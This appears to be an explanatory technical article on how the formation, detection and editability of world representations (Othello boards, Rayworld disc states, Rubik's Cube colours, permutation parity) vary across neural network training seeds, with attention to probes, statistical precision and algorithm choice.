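# How much the formation of world representations varies between training seeds

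## Training seeds and the detection of world representations

A world representation is an encoding, in a neural network's internal activity, of the hidden situation that generates its data. The usual example is a network trained only on lists of moves from a board game, which can learn to encode where the pieces are after each move. A number called the training seed normally determines both the network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Training again with a different seed produces a network with the same design but different weights. The second network may not encode the board, or it may do so earlier or later in training or in a different form.

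### Reading a board from activations

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can flip several times in a game, so the board after thirty moves is a complicated function of the list of moves.

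*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal Othello play. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own symbol, and the network learned to predict the next symbol in a game. It was given no information about the rules, the board or the colours of the pieces. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising the training games does not explain this. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a network trained on the remaining games still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

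The transformer here processes its input in eight successive layers. After each layer, it has a vector of 512 numbers, called activations, for every move in the list. The vector for the twentieth move depends only on the first twenty moves. The model computes the probabilities for the next move from the last layer's vector. Researchers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so they can later compute the activations from any saved step.

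To test whether a network represents the board, a researcher freezes its weights, runs it on many games, and stores the activations after a chosen layer together with the true board at each moment. A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict the board from those activations. For each square, a linear probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 activations, one for each state the square can be in, and predicts the state with the largest sum. Linear probes are deliberately weak, so if one succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation needed to track flips. A probe with a hidden layer can do more of that computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the network did.

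Whether a probe detects a world representation depends on the labels as well as the kind of probe. Li and colleagues labelled squares as black, white or empty. Their linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, so they concluded that the encoding was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled discs as mine or yours relative to the player to move, and a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A negative probing result therefore applies only to the kind of probe and the labels used.

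High accuracy can also mean little. Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% by always naming the likeliest state of each square at each point in the game, without looking at the network at all. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, correct for this with a score they call Probe Skill:

Probe Skill = 1 − (probe error / error of a guess that ignores the model)

The baseline for Othello is to guess the most common state of each square. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than this baseline, and 1 means it makes no errors. On standard Othello, a linear probe scored 0.975 on a trained network.

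That score should be compared with two baselines. The same kind of probe scored 0.577 on an untrained network, whose random weights scramble the moves but do not erase them. A linear probe applied directly to the raw list of moves scored 0.792. Training therefore seems to have added about 0.4 over the untrained network. The gain over the raw moves was less than 0.2, although that still means about eight times fewer errors. The comparison with the raw moves corresponds to a criterion for calling a world model "learned". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that no equally simple function should be able to extract the world model directly from the input. From here on, "decodable" means that a probe reads a world state from the trained network's activations clearly better than from either baseline.

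### Whether the network uses the board

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. A layer could hold the board in one part of its vector while later layers use only another part. Because a probe can combine hundreds of numbers, it may also find a weighted sum that happens to match a feature that plays no role in the output.

Editing a model's activations tests whether the model uses the board state that a probe detects. The researcher takes a partial game, picks one disc, and changes the activations until the probe classifies the disc as the opposite colour. The remaining layers then compute a prediction as usual. If they use the encoded board, the predicted moves should be the legal moves of the altered board. Li and colleagues did this in 1,000 cases, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Scored against the altered board,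 the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Nanda and colleagues got a similar drop, from 2.72 to 0.10, just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

Brodjian and colleagues turn the test into a score, the Edit Index:

Edit Index = (d_original − d_altered) / (d_original + d_altered)

Here d_original is the distance from the prediction after the edit to the correct prediction for the original board, and d_altered is its distance to the correct prediction for the altered board. Both distances include only the squares whose legality the edit changes. The index runs from −1, where the edit has no effect, to +1, where the network's prediction for these squares is exactly correct for the altered board. An edit counts as successful if the index is at least +0.4 and the error over the whole prediction falls by at least a quarter. A state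 is editable when changing its encoding changes the prediction in this way.

The two properties do not always occur together. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same architecture on standard Othello and on three simplified games. "No flips" means that discs keep their colour, and "adjacent" means that a player may place a disc next to any of their own discs.

| Rules | Probe Skill, raw moves | Probe Skill, untrained network | Probe Skill, trained network | Edit Index, linear probe |
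|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Adjacent, flips | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

In the standard game without flips, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order. A disc's square determines its colour, so a probe is perfect even on an untrained network, and the edit has no effect. In the adjacent game without flips, a researcher who compared the trained network only with an untrained one would credit training with a gain of 0.4, even though the raw moves already contain everything the probe finds.

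Whether editing a network's board representation changes its moves as intended also depends on depth. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a one-layer Othello network that encoded the board linearly and played mostly legal moves, but editing the encoded board did not steer it. In their eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and failed in the last two, where the probe was near its peak accuracy. Comparing editability between seeds therefore requires searching all the layers or holding the layer constant. A failed edit is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because another method may work. In the adjacent game with flips, Brodjian and colleagues reached +0.66 by computing the activations directly from the desired board, without the probe.

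### What a training seed fixes

A computer draws its "random" numbers from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value, so the same seed gives the same numbers. A run is one complete training from one seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained small language models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. The architecture, dataset, code and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the batch size) stayed the same. The training software shuffles documents before it packs them into sequences of equal length, so a new seed also changed which texts shared a sequence. This does not happen with Othello, where each game is its own sequence.

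Many networks are also trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the activations at each step, and the seed determines which ones. The Othello networks of Brodjian and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1. How much this affects world representations is unknown. For speech models, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that when four seeds were retrained without dropout, the standard deviation of the main measure was still 78% of the original, so dropout was a minor source of variation there.

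What differs between runs with different seeds depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but was not passed to the routine that shuffles the data, so all three runs in each group went through the examples in the same order. The reported spread is therefore probably too small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order, so either can be varied alone.

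The same seed may not give exactly the same network when several processors share the work, because they may add numbers in a different order and round differently. Some set-ups do reproduce the network exactly. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) retrains each run from its seed and confirms with a digital fingerprint that the weights match. *The FID Lottery* (2026) isolates the effect of rounding by retraining an image generator 24 times under identical seeds, and attributes the spread between ordinary runs to the intended random draws rather than to rounding.

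Differences between published models are mostly not seed variation in this sense. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven model families, and a gap between two of them could come from their design as easily as from chance. Papers can also agree because they study the same run. Nanda and colleagues analysed the weights that Li and colleagues had released, so their result confirms and refines the earlier finding but does not show that a second seed would give the same encoding.

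Probes also have seeds, because fitting one usually involves random starting values and a random split of the games into fitting and test sets. Refitting with another probe seed measures the probe's noise on one fixed network, but doesn't show how a retrained network would differ. Readers therefore can't interpret an error bar on a probing result unless the paper states which seed varied. When Brodjian and colleagues refitted linear probes six to ten times, Probe Skill changed by at most 0.0007, less than the standard deviation of 0.003 between training seeds on standard Othello.

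### Four quantities that can vary

A training run is best treated as one draw from a distribution of possible outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) take this view of language-model abilities and find that the distribution is sometimes bimodal, with one peak of failed runs and another of successful ones. The average over such runs may not describe any individual run. For world representations, it is useful to distinguish four properties of the distribution.

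- The formation probability is the share of seeds whose run passes a stated threshold, for instance a Probe Skill of 0.9, within the training budget. If k of n runs pass, the estimate is k/n.
- The onset time is the first training step at which the measure passes the threshold.
- The final level is the value of the measure at the end of training.
- The form is the way the network encodes the state: in which layers, linearly or not, under which labels, and through which internal computation.

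The first three apply to editability as well, with the Edit Index in place of Probe Skill.

A study of modular arithmetic shows why reports should give separate figures for how often a representation forms and when it forms. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. They measured test accuracy rather than a world representation, but the same distinction applies. They checked accuracy every 200 epochs (passes through the training data), recorded the first check above 95%, and stopped at 50,000 epochs. They trained their baseline one-layer network with five seeds on each of five data splits, and 8 of the 25 runs passed 95%, after a mean of 37,350 epochs. Counting the other 17 runs as 50,000 epochs raises the mean to 45,952. Neither figure is the true average delay, since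 the first leaves out the slow runs and the second depends on when the researchers stopped training.

A run that crosses a threshold does not always stay above it. All 25 two-layer baseline runs in the same study rose above 95%, but 22 later fell back to 95% or below in at least one check, and 23 finished above 95%. Onset therefore has to mean the first crossing, with the final level reported separately.

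The measured onset also depends on the threshold chosen. In standard Othello, a threshold of 0.7 would be nearly useless because the raw moves alone give a Probe Skill of 0.792, so a network could pass it by carrying the moves forward without working out any flips. Even sensible thresholds can give different results. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), tightening the rule for detecting a training phase lengthened one measured interval between phases by up to 43%. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) uses a different threshold for one set of experiments, which it says partly explains why two of its plots do not line up. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) avoid a threshold by fitting straight segments to the curve and taking the first bend as the onset, though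 they note that such estimates from a single run can be noisy.

Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely onset can be dated. The PolyPythias runs have checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. If a representation forms at step 600 in one seed and step 900 in another, it first appears at the step 1,000 checkpoint in both, so both seeds seem to have the same onset time. Aoyama and colleagues had a more severe version of this problem when they studied induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. The first available checkpoint of the OLMo language models comes after about 4 billion tokens, probably later than the change they wanted to date. With such a late first checkpoint, every seed would get the same onset time, even if the change happened at different steps.

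## Othello and Rubik's Cube models trained from several seeds

The most direct evidence on seed variation comes from Brodjian and colleagues, who trained each network from three seeds. They used the four sets of Othello rules and a simulated world they built, called Rayworld. In Rayworld, two discs move across a flat area at constant speed, and an observer casts a fan of 128 rays into it. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits neither. The network receives only these lines of 128 numbers and learns to predict the next line. The world state is the position and velocity of both discs. In one variant, the discs sometimes vanish for up to 12 frames. In four others, the discs are larger and the observer uses 5, 8, 16 or 128 rays.

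All ten variants used the same eight-layer transformer and 18 million training sequences. Each variant's main run used seed 0 and lasted 780,000 steps. Two more runs, with seeds 1 and 2, stopped at 512,000 steps, and the researchers compared them with the main run's checkpoint at that step. The comparison is fair because the learning rate stayed constant after the first 2,000 steps, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run should be equivalent to the final checkpoint of a shorter one.

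Brodjian and colleagues don't specify whether the seed sets the initial weights, the order of the games or both. They generated the games using separate recorded seeds, so the three runs of a variant probably trained on the same games. If the runs also saw the games in the same order, the reported spread is probably too small.

### Decodability across three seeds

The researchers fitted new probes to every network and edited its activations in three ways. The first method shifts the activations along the linear probe's directions. The second, gradient steering, changes them in 100 small steps until a probe with a hidden layer outputs the desired state. The third uses an inverse map, a small network that computes activations from a state, the reverse of what a probe does. These activations then replace the originals at one layer.

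The table gives the main run's scores at 780,000 steps. The standard deviation between the three seeds at 512,000 steps is in brackets.

| Variant | Probe Skill, linear | Edit Index, linear probe | Edit Index, gradient steering | Edit Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.975 (0.003) | +0.82 (0.015) | +0.83 (0.012) | +0.81 (0.034) |
| Othello, adjacent, flips | 0.947 (0.000) | +0.35 (0.245) | −0.06 (0.073) | +0.66 (0.028) |
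| Othello, adjacent, no flips | 0.988 (0.001) | −0.23 (0.196) | −0.96 (0.005) | −0.03 (0.422) |
| Othello, standard, no flips | 1.000 (0.000) | −0.95 (0.001) | −0.97 (0.002) | −0.93 (0.026) |
| Rayworld, standard | 0.872 (0.002) | −0.10 (0.042) | −0.16 (0.027) | +0.59 (0.005) |

Probe Skill hardly varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.004 in every variant, for both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer. On standard Othello the standard deviation was 0.003, and most of that seems to reflect real differences between the networks, since refitting the probe on one network changed the score far less.

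The standard deviation of 0.003 is about 0.3% of the mean Probe Skill of 0.975 (the coefficient of variation). But a score of 0.975 leaves 0.025 of the baseline error, and 0.003 is 12% of that. The relative spread across the same three networks would therefore be about 40 times as large for the probe's error rate as for its skill.

### The precision of three runs

Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Suppose the scores of different seeds are normally distributed with true standard deviation σ, and n runs give the estimate s. Then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.378, and solving for σ gives the interval:

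s × √(2 / 7.378) ≤ σ ≤ s × √(2 / 0.0506), or 0.52s ≤ σ ≤ 6.3s

For standard Othello, s = 0.003, with an interval from about 0.0016 to 0.019. Even the upper end is only about a tenth of the trained network's 0.183 advantage over the raw moves, so the conclusion that typical seeds end up with a similarly decodable board holds despite the small sample.

The other Rayworld variants add some confidence. Across all six, the standard deviation of the linear probe's skill between seeds was 0.002 to 0.004. If the true standard deviation is the same for all six, pooling them gives 12 degrees of freedom and an interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.004. These results don't establish whether Othello networks vary as little.

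The normality assumption is the weak point, because if some seeds never formed a board representation, the distribution would be bimodal, and three successful runs would give no information about the second peak. All three standard Othello networks clearly exceeded a Probe Skill of 0.9, so the estimated formation probability is 3/3. But if 30% of seeds failed, three runs would still all succeed 34% of the time (0.7³). The three networks for the adjacent game with flips also decoded the board better than the raw moves did. At the same failure rate, all six runs would succeed 12% of the time. These results make frequent failure unlikely in this setting, but they can't rule out occasional failure.

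### Low variance without learning

The standard deviation can also be zero because the probe can already decode the board before training, as in the standard game without flips. Seeds then can't differ in how well they learn it. In the adjacent game without flips, a probe on the trained network only matched one on the raw moves, so the spread of 0.001 is hardly more informative.

Rayworld has a milder form of the problem. In the standard variant, a hidden-layer probe scored 0.973 on a trained network but already scored 0.945 on an untrained one, so the small standard deviation between seeds (at most 0.001) is weak evidence that training consistently forms a world representation. The variant with vanishing discs is a better test because the network has to keep track of a disc's position while it is hidden. In that variant, training raised the score from 0.870 to 0.979, and the standard deviation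 was still only 0.001.

Dividing the spread between seeds by the gain from training over the better baseline gives a more useful figure. For standard Othello, this is 0.003 / 0.183, or about 1.6%. For the standard game without flips, it is 0/0, which is undefined and supports no conclusion about seeds.

### Editability across three seeds

Editing results were usually stable too. Brodjian and colleagues also tested four of the Rayworld networks with coarser, categorical descriptions of disc positions, bringing the total to 42 combinations of state description and editing method. Editing succeeded in 17 of them, with a standard deviation of the Edit Index of at most 0.034. It failed in the other 25, but the standard deviation was still at most 0.073 in 22 of these, so a failed edit is not generally a sign of unstable training. The three exceptions, at 0.196, 0.245 and 0.422, all come from the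 two adjacent versions of Othello.

Some of the smaller differences between seeds may come from fitting the linear probe rather than from training the network. Refitting the probe on a fixed network changed the Edit Index by up to 0.016, about as much as the standard deviation of 0.015 between seeds on standard Othello.

In two of the three exceptions, most of the spread comes from how the researchers chose the edit settings. An edit with the linear probe depends on the layer and the size of the change, and they tried 108 combinations on Othello. They reported the highest Edit Index among the settings that left the overall prediction no worse than without the edit. If none did, they used the setting with the smallest overall error. A strong edit close to the cutoff can therefore qualify for one seed and narrowly miss for another, so the reported index can differ sharply even though the two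 networks respond almost identically. When the researchers used the main run's settings for all three seeds, the standard deviations of 0.245 and 0.196 fell to between 0.05 and 0.07.

The same choice can matter as much within a single network. In the adjacent game with flips, always picking the setting with the smallest overall error lowers the main run's index from +0.35 to +0.03, a bigger change than the standard deviation between seeds. Brodjian and colleagues still chose settings separately for each seed in their main figures because this reproduces what another team would get by rerunning everything. The figures with fixed settings are better for judging how much the networks themselves differ.

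The third exception, the inverse map in the adjacent game without flips, is harder to explain. The standard deviation was 0.422, and it was still 0.32 with fixed settings. Brodjian and colleagues report refits on fixed networks only for linear probes, so part of the 0.32 could come from fitting the map, and the rest would come from real differences between networks.

Further tests of this variant suggest a possible cause of such a difference. A map fitted only to positions after 20 moves edited the network well at that point, with an index of +0.86. It also worked at nearby even-numbered moves, but at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is about to move, the index was between −0.22 and −0.30. The network may therefore encode colours differently on the two players' turns, in which case a single map for all moves would have to fit both encodings. How badly that map fails could then depend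 on details of the encoding that vary with the seed.

The overall quality of a prediction can also vary between networks when the Edit Index barely does. In the adjacent game with flips, the inverse map worked best at the same layer in all three networks, with an average index of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.03. But the edit reduced the error over the whole prediction by 40% in one network and by 59% in another. It changed the predictions for the affected squares about equally well in each network but made those for other squares worse by different amounts.

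### Error bars in the original Othello study

Li and colleagues also published standard deviations for their probing results, but these do not measure variation between training seeds. They repeated "the same experiment" 100 times with different random seeds. The error rates had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points, so they concluded that their results were robust to randomness.

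They do not state that they retrained the transformer, and they seem to have only refitted the probes. The spread was 0.03 to 0.09 points for an untrained network and 0.04 to 0.10 for networks trained on random or tournament games. New training runs would probably have produced more variation among the trained networks. Retraining would also have taken a long time. Brodjian and colleagues needed 19 to 26 hours on one graphics card to train an Othello network of the same architecture, so 100 retrainings on each of the two datasets would take around 4,000 hours or more at that rate.

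On this reading, the error bars cover only noise in the probe. They are good evidence that the gap between linear probes and probes with a hidden layer was not due to chance in fitting the probes. They are not evidence that a second network trained on the same games would have the same gap. The networks retrained by Brodjian and colleagues provide part of that evidence, but only for discs labelled as mine or yours.

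### Five seeds on the Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube study used more seeds but reported less about how they differed. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained five seeds for each main configuration. The smaller of their two cubes is a 2×2×2 with 24 coloured squares, and every position can be solved in at most 11 moves. The network receives the colours of a scrambled cube and predicts a shortest solution, move by move. Its input doesn't include the cube's colours after each move, so the intermediate positions are a hidden world state.

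The study trained one group of networks only to predict moves. A second group first learned to predict the colours of all squares after random moves, and then trained on solutions. A third learned both tasks together. Because the last two groups were trained directly on the world state, only the first tests whether a representation forms without such training.

Linear probes read the cube's colours more accurately from the networks that had learned to predict them, and those networks were also easier to steer. To test steering, Gupta and colleagues replaced the encoded cube with another that was equally far from the solution but shared none of its good next moves. They counted the edit as successful if the network's top move was good for the new cube. They plot these results and average the probe accuracies over the five seeds, but they give no numerical spread for either measure, so we can't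 tell from the study how much either varied between seeds.

They do give standard deviations for how well the networks solve cubes, but this is at best indirect evidence. On the standard 3×3×3 cube, networks trained only on moves solved 15.0% of test positions, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds. Networks trained on colour prediction first solved 24.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and those trained on both tasks together solved 26.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Learning the state therefore improved the results by far more than they varied between seeds.

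On the smaller cube, the spread was sometimes much wider. After further training that rewarded solved cubes, the networks without colour prediction found a shortest solution for 8.0% of positions, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. That is a coefficient of variation of 35%, compared with 9% for the networks that had learned the colours first. With five runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation is 0.60 to 2.9 times the estimate, or 1.7 to 8.0 points here. On the larger cube, before the reward training, the networks that had learned the colours first varied slightly more, even relative to their mean, so it is too early to conclude that learning the state makes training more repeatable.

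This spread in performance may not reflect a spread in world representations. Probe accuracy and solving accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 in another experiment on the larger cube, but that experiment compared 41 networks with different amounts of colour-prediction training. The correlation might not hold among networks that differ only in their seed.

### A failure in one run of three

The clearest example of differences between seeds comes from networks that predict the effects of actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three seeds of LeWorldModel, a video-prediction network, on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge. A probe reads the object's speed from the network's activations. Vakalis applied the same actions in the simulator and in the network, then compared the change in speed the network predicted five steps ahead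 with the change in the simulator.

The scores below are R², where 1 is perfect. For the effect of an action, a score below 0 means doing worse than predicting no effect. The third column gives the same probe's score on the network's encoding of the real outcome, to check that the probe can detect the effect.

| Run | Current speed | Effect, from the real outcome | Effect, from the network's prediction | 95% interval for the prediction |
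|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.555 | 0.763 | −0.869 | −1.003 to −0.760 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.733 | 0.287 | 0.212 to 0.352 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.367 | 0.338 to 0.391 |

The current speed was about equally decodable in all three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, but the standard deviation for the predicted effect was 0.69. Probing only the current speed would have made the three networks look nearly identical. The intervals come from resampling the 96 groups of test cases within each run. The first run's interval is far from the other two, so the choice of test cases can't explain the failure.

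The rate of this failure is unknown, because one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The rate also depends on the task and the model's design. On a simulated running task called Cheetah, all three LeWorldModel runs failed severely, with scores between −3.4 and −6.3. None of the five runs of a different network, PreJEPA, failed severely, and their scores were close to zero. The PreJEPA runs shared one fixed image encoder and retrained only the part that predicts the effects of actions, so the seed could affect less of the network.

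This test also differs from editing an Othello board, because Vakalis changed the action given to the network and left the encoded state alone. The result supports the idea that networks from which a state can be decoded similarly well may still use it differently, but it can't show how often Othello networks would differ in this way.

### Final scores and onset

Nearly all of these measurements were taken at the end of training, so they reveal little about onset time. The three standard Othello networks had all formed a decodable board by step 512,000, after about seven passes through the training games. One could have formed it at step 20,000 and another at step 200,000, and both could still have reached the same final score. The scores may agree so closely because long training gives slow runs time to catch up.

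In the main Rubik's Cube experiments, training ended once performance on held-out positions stopped improving, so different seeds may have trained for different numbers of steps. To compare when world representations form, a researcher would need to fit probes to checkpoints from each seed at the same steps.

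## Runs that track the same state in two different ways

Models from two training runs can both learn to track the same world state but compute it differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found this in language models they trained to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. In some of their experiments, changing only the order of the training data changed which of two methods a model learned.

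### Rearranging three objects

The model reads a list of rearrangements of three objects and predicts their current order after each one. Three objects have six possible orders and six possible rearrangements, including the one that leaves everything in place. Suppose the objects start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the model has to take the order of the swaps into account.

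Any rearrangement can be built from swaps, and the number of swaps needed to build a given rearrangement is either always even or always odd, which is called its parity. Starting from ABC, an even number of swaps can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number can only lead to BAC, ACB or CBA. Parity is much easier to track than the full order, because the model only has to count the odd rearrangements so far, regardless of when they occurred. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three of six for three objects and 60 of 120 for five.

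Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for three objects and another million for five. They trained models on 90% of the sequences for 20 epochs. Unlike the Othello networks, these models were trained directly on the world state, since the target at every position was the correct order of the objects. The experiments therefore show only how a model computes a state it is trained to output.

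### The associative algorithm

The researchers found no evidence that any model tracks the state by applying the rearrangements one at a time. A transformer that applied one rearrangement per layer would need about 100 layers for these sequences, and the main model, Pythia-160M, has 12.

Some runs instead seem to use the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring rearrangements first and applies them later. For example, a sequence of four moves might swap the first two objects, swap the last two, then repeat both swaps. The first layer combines each pair of moves into one rearrangement, "move the first object to the end". The second layer combines the two pairs into "move the first object to the end, twice", which turns ABC into CAB. Applying the four swaps one by one gives the same result.

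Each layer doubles the length of the stretch that a position covers. Suppose each position covers m moves when a layer begins. If old(t) is the rearrangement that position t holds before that layer and new(t) is the one it holds afterwards, then:

new(t) = old(t − m) · old(t)

The dot means applying the left rearrangement first. In the first layer m is 1, because each position starts with only its own rearrangement. It doubles with every layer after that. Once the stretch reaches the start of the sequence, the stored rearrangement gives the current order, and later layers pass it on. Seven layers are enough for 100 moves, because 2^7 is 128.

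### The parity-associative algorithm

Other runs seem to compute parity separately. Their early layers compute the parity at every position. With three objects, this leaves three possible orders. The later layers determine which of the three is correct, again by combining stretches that double in length.

Attention heads let one position in a sequence draw on earlier ones, and some heads in the early layers of these models focus on odd rearrangements. In a three-object model of this type, the strongest such head paid significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a three-object associative model, the highest figure for any head was 3%.

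Even runs that learn the same algorithm can arrange their activations differently. In the parity-associative models for three objects, the activations for the six possible orders form a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other. Each even order sits opposite an odd one, but the pairings differ between models.

### Telling the algorithms apart

Probing for parity distinguishes the two algorithms well. A linear probe can read parity from the early layers in parity-associative runs, but only from the last layer or not at all in associative runs. Probing for the current order doesn't distinguish them well, because accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth in both cases.

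A linear probe can identify the exact order but not its parity, even though the order determines the parity, because a linear probe can only separate two groups with a flat boundary. If the six orders were arranged around a circle with even and odd ones alternating, a linear probe could identify each order, but no straight line would separate the even ones from the odd ones.

A second test, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the model on both versions. They then reran the changed version, replacing the activations after one layer with those from the original run at every position up to a chosen point. The score is 1 if this fully restores the original prediction and 0 if it has no effect.

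In an associative model, the effect of the first rearrangement reaches further along the sequence with each layer. With eight rearrangements, the final answer depends on the copy at position 2 after the first layer, position 4 after the second and position 8 after the third. The stretch of positions that must be replaced to restore the prediction therefore doubles with each layer.

A parity-associative model gives the same pattern when both versions of the sequence have the same parity. When the parities differ, the last position already holds the wrong parity after the early layers, so replacing the earlier positions restores only the rest of the answer. The model then predicts orders with the wrong parity.

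The two tests always agreed on each model's type. The researchers caution that a model could pass both tests without following either algorithm exactly, so "associative" and "parity-associative" are best read as names for two clusters of behaviour.

### How often each algorithm forms

Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, using up to 12 data orders. Some models started from weights pretrained on text and others from random weights. Size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not.

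In one experiment, two of five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of gradually increasing length learned the associative algorithm, and the other three learned the parity-associative one. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the share of runs that learn the associative algorithm is about 5% to 85%.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) repeated the three-object task with Pythia-160M. Of three models trained from random weights, one learned parity first and two were associative. The one pretrained model was also associative. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Pythia models trained from random weights favour parity. But in a larger experiment with new seeds, seven of eight 12-layer models learned parity first. If the true rate were the same in both experiments, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time, so chance is a reasonable explanation.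 Shallower versions that started from the same weights learned parity first in seven of eight runs with 3 layers, five of eight with 4 layers and seven of eight with 7 layers.

For five objects, they trained much narrower transformers, with 36 seeds at each of three depths. None of the runs was associative. Parity came first in 33 of the 36 runs with 4 layers, 28 with 8 layers and 31 with 12 layers. The other runs made too little progress to show either pattern. At each depth, the 95% interval for the share of associative runs goes up to about 10%. Li, Guo and Andreas, however, found both algorithms with five objects, using larger models. The chance that a seed produces a given algorithm therefore depends heavily on the model and the training procedure, and a rate measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

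### Early signs and steering

A model's errors early in training show which algorithm it will end up with. Associative models improve on parity and the exact order together, while parity-associative models first learn parity across all 100 positions and then the exact order. Li, Guo and Andreas could therefore classify most of their runs after 10,000 training steps, before the full probing and patching patterns appeared.

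The researchers classified runs by a cutoff length, the sequence length at which accuracy drops below 98%. In associative models, parity and the exact order have the same cutoff. In parity-associative models, parity stays accurate on longer sequences than the exact order does. Associative models generally handled longer sequences and reached a lower loss sooner, so the algorithm a model learns affects its performance.

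The five GPT-2 models trained on increasing lengths were all perfect on sequences of 25 moves, so a test limited to that length would not have shown the difference between them. When the researchers moved on to 50 moves, the associative models could already handle the longer sequences and the others could not.

Earlier training can also influence which algorithm a model learns. In one experiment, models starting from random weights first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents made of the six rearrangement symbols, with each document favouring some symbols over others. All of these models later learned the associative algorithm. A second set of documents with different symbol frequencies had the same effect, but documents of uniformly random symbols did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm.

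Training on parity first instead led both GPT-2 and Pythia models to learn the parity-associative algorithm. It did so consistently even in pretrained Pythia models, which normally favour the associative algorithm. Variation between seeds can therefore largely disappear when an earlier stage of training favours one solution.

### Runs that learn only part of the state

Some networks never learn to track more than parity on long sequences. Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers on three objects with three seeds. Averaged over positions 17 to 100, all three predicted the parity correctly about 99.9% of the time and the exact order about 33.3% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the three orders with that parity. With four objects, a linear probe read the parity with over 99.9% accuracy but picked the correct order from the 12 remaining only 8.24% of the time, compared with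 8.33% by chance. In these settings, networks trained from different seeds form closely similar but incomplete representations of the world state.

Recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a summary forward, varied more. Zhang and Li trained two common types, LSTMs and GRUs, on five objects, which have 120 possible orders. They identified stages in training at which a network had narrowed these orders to a fixed number but could not distinguish between the remaining ones.

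| Run | Orders still confused at each stage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM 1 | 60, then 10, then 2 | 50.0% |
| LSTM 2 | 24, then 6, then 2 | 100.0% |
| LSTM 3 | 60, then 4 | 48.7% |
| GRU 1 | 60, then 12, then 3 | 99.7% |
| GRU 2 | 60, then 12, then 3 | 100.0% |
| GRU 3 | 60, then 12, then 3 | 33.2% |

The first and third LSTMs learned parity first, which narrows the possible orders to 60. The second had no parity stage and instead learned to track the position of one object, then two, then three, and finally all five. All three GRUs learned parity first, then the position of one object as well, then the position of a second. One of them was still at this last stage when training ended. Three seeds per design are too few to conclude that GRUs are more consistent in general. At a higher learning rate, all three GRUs got little further than parity.

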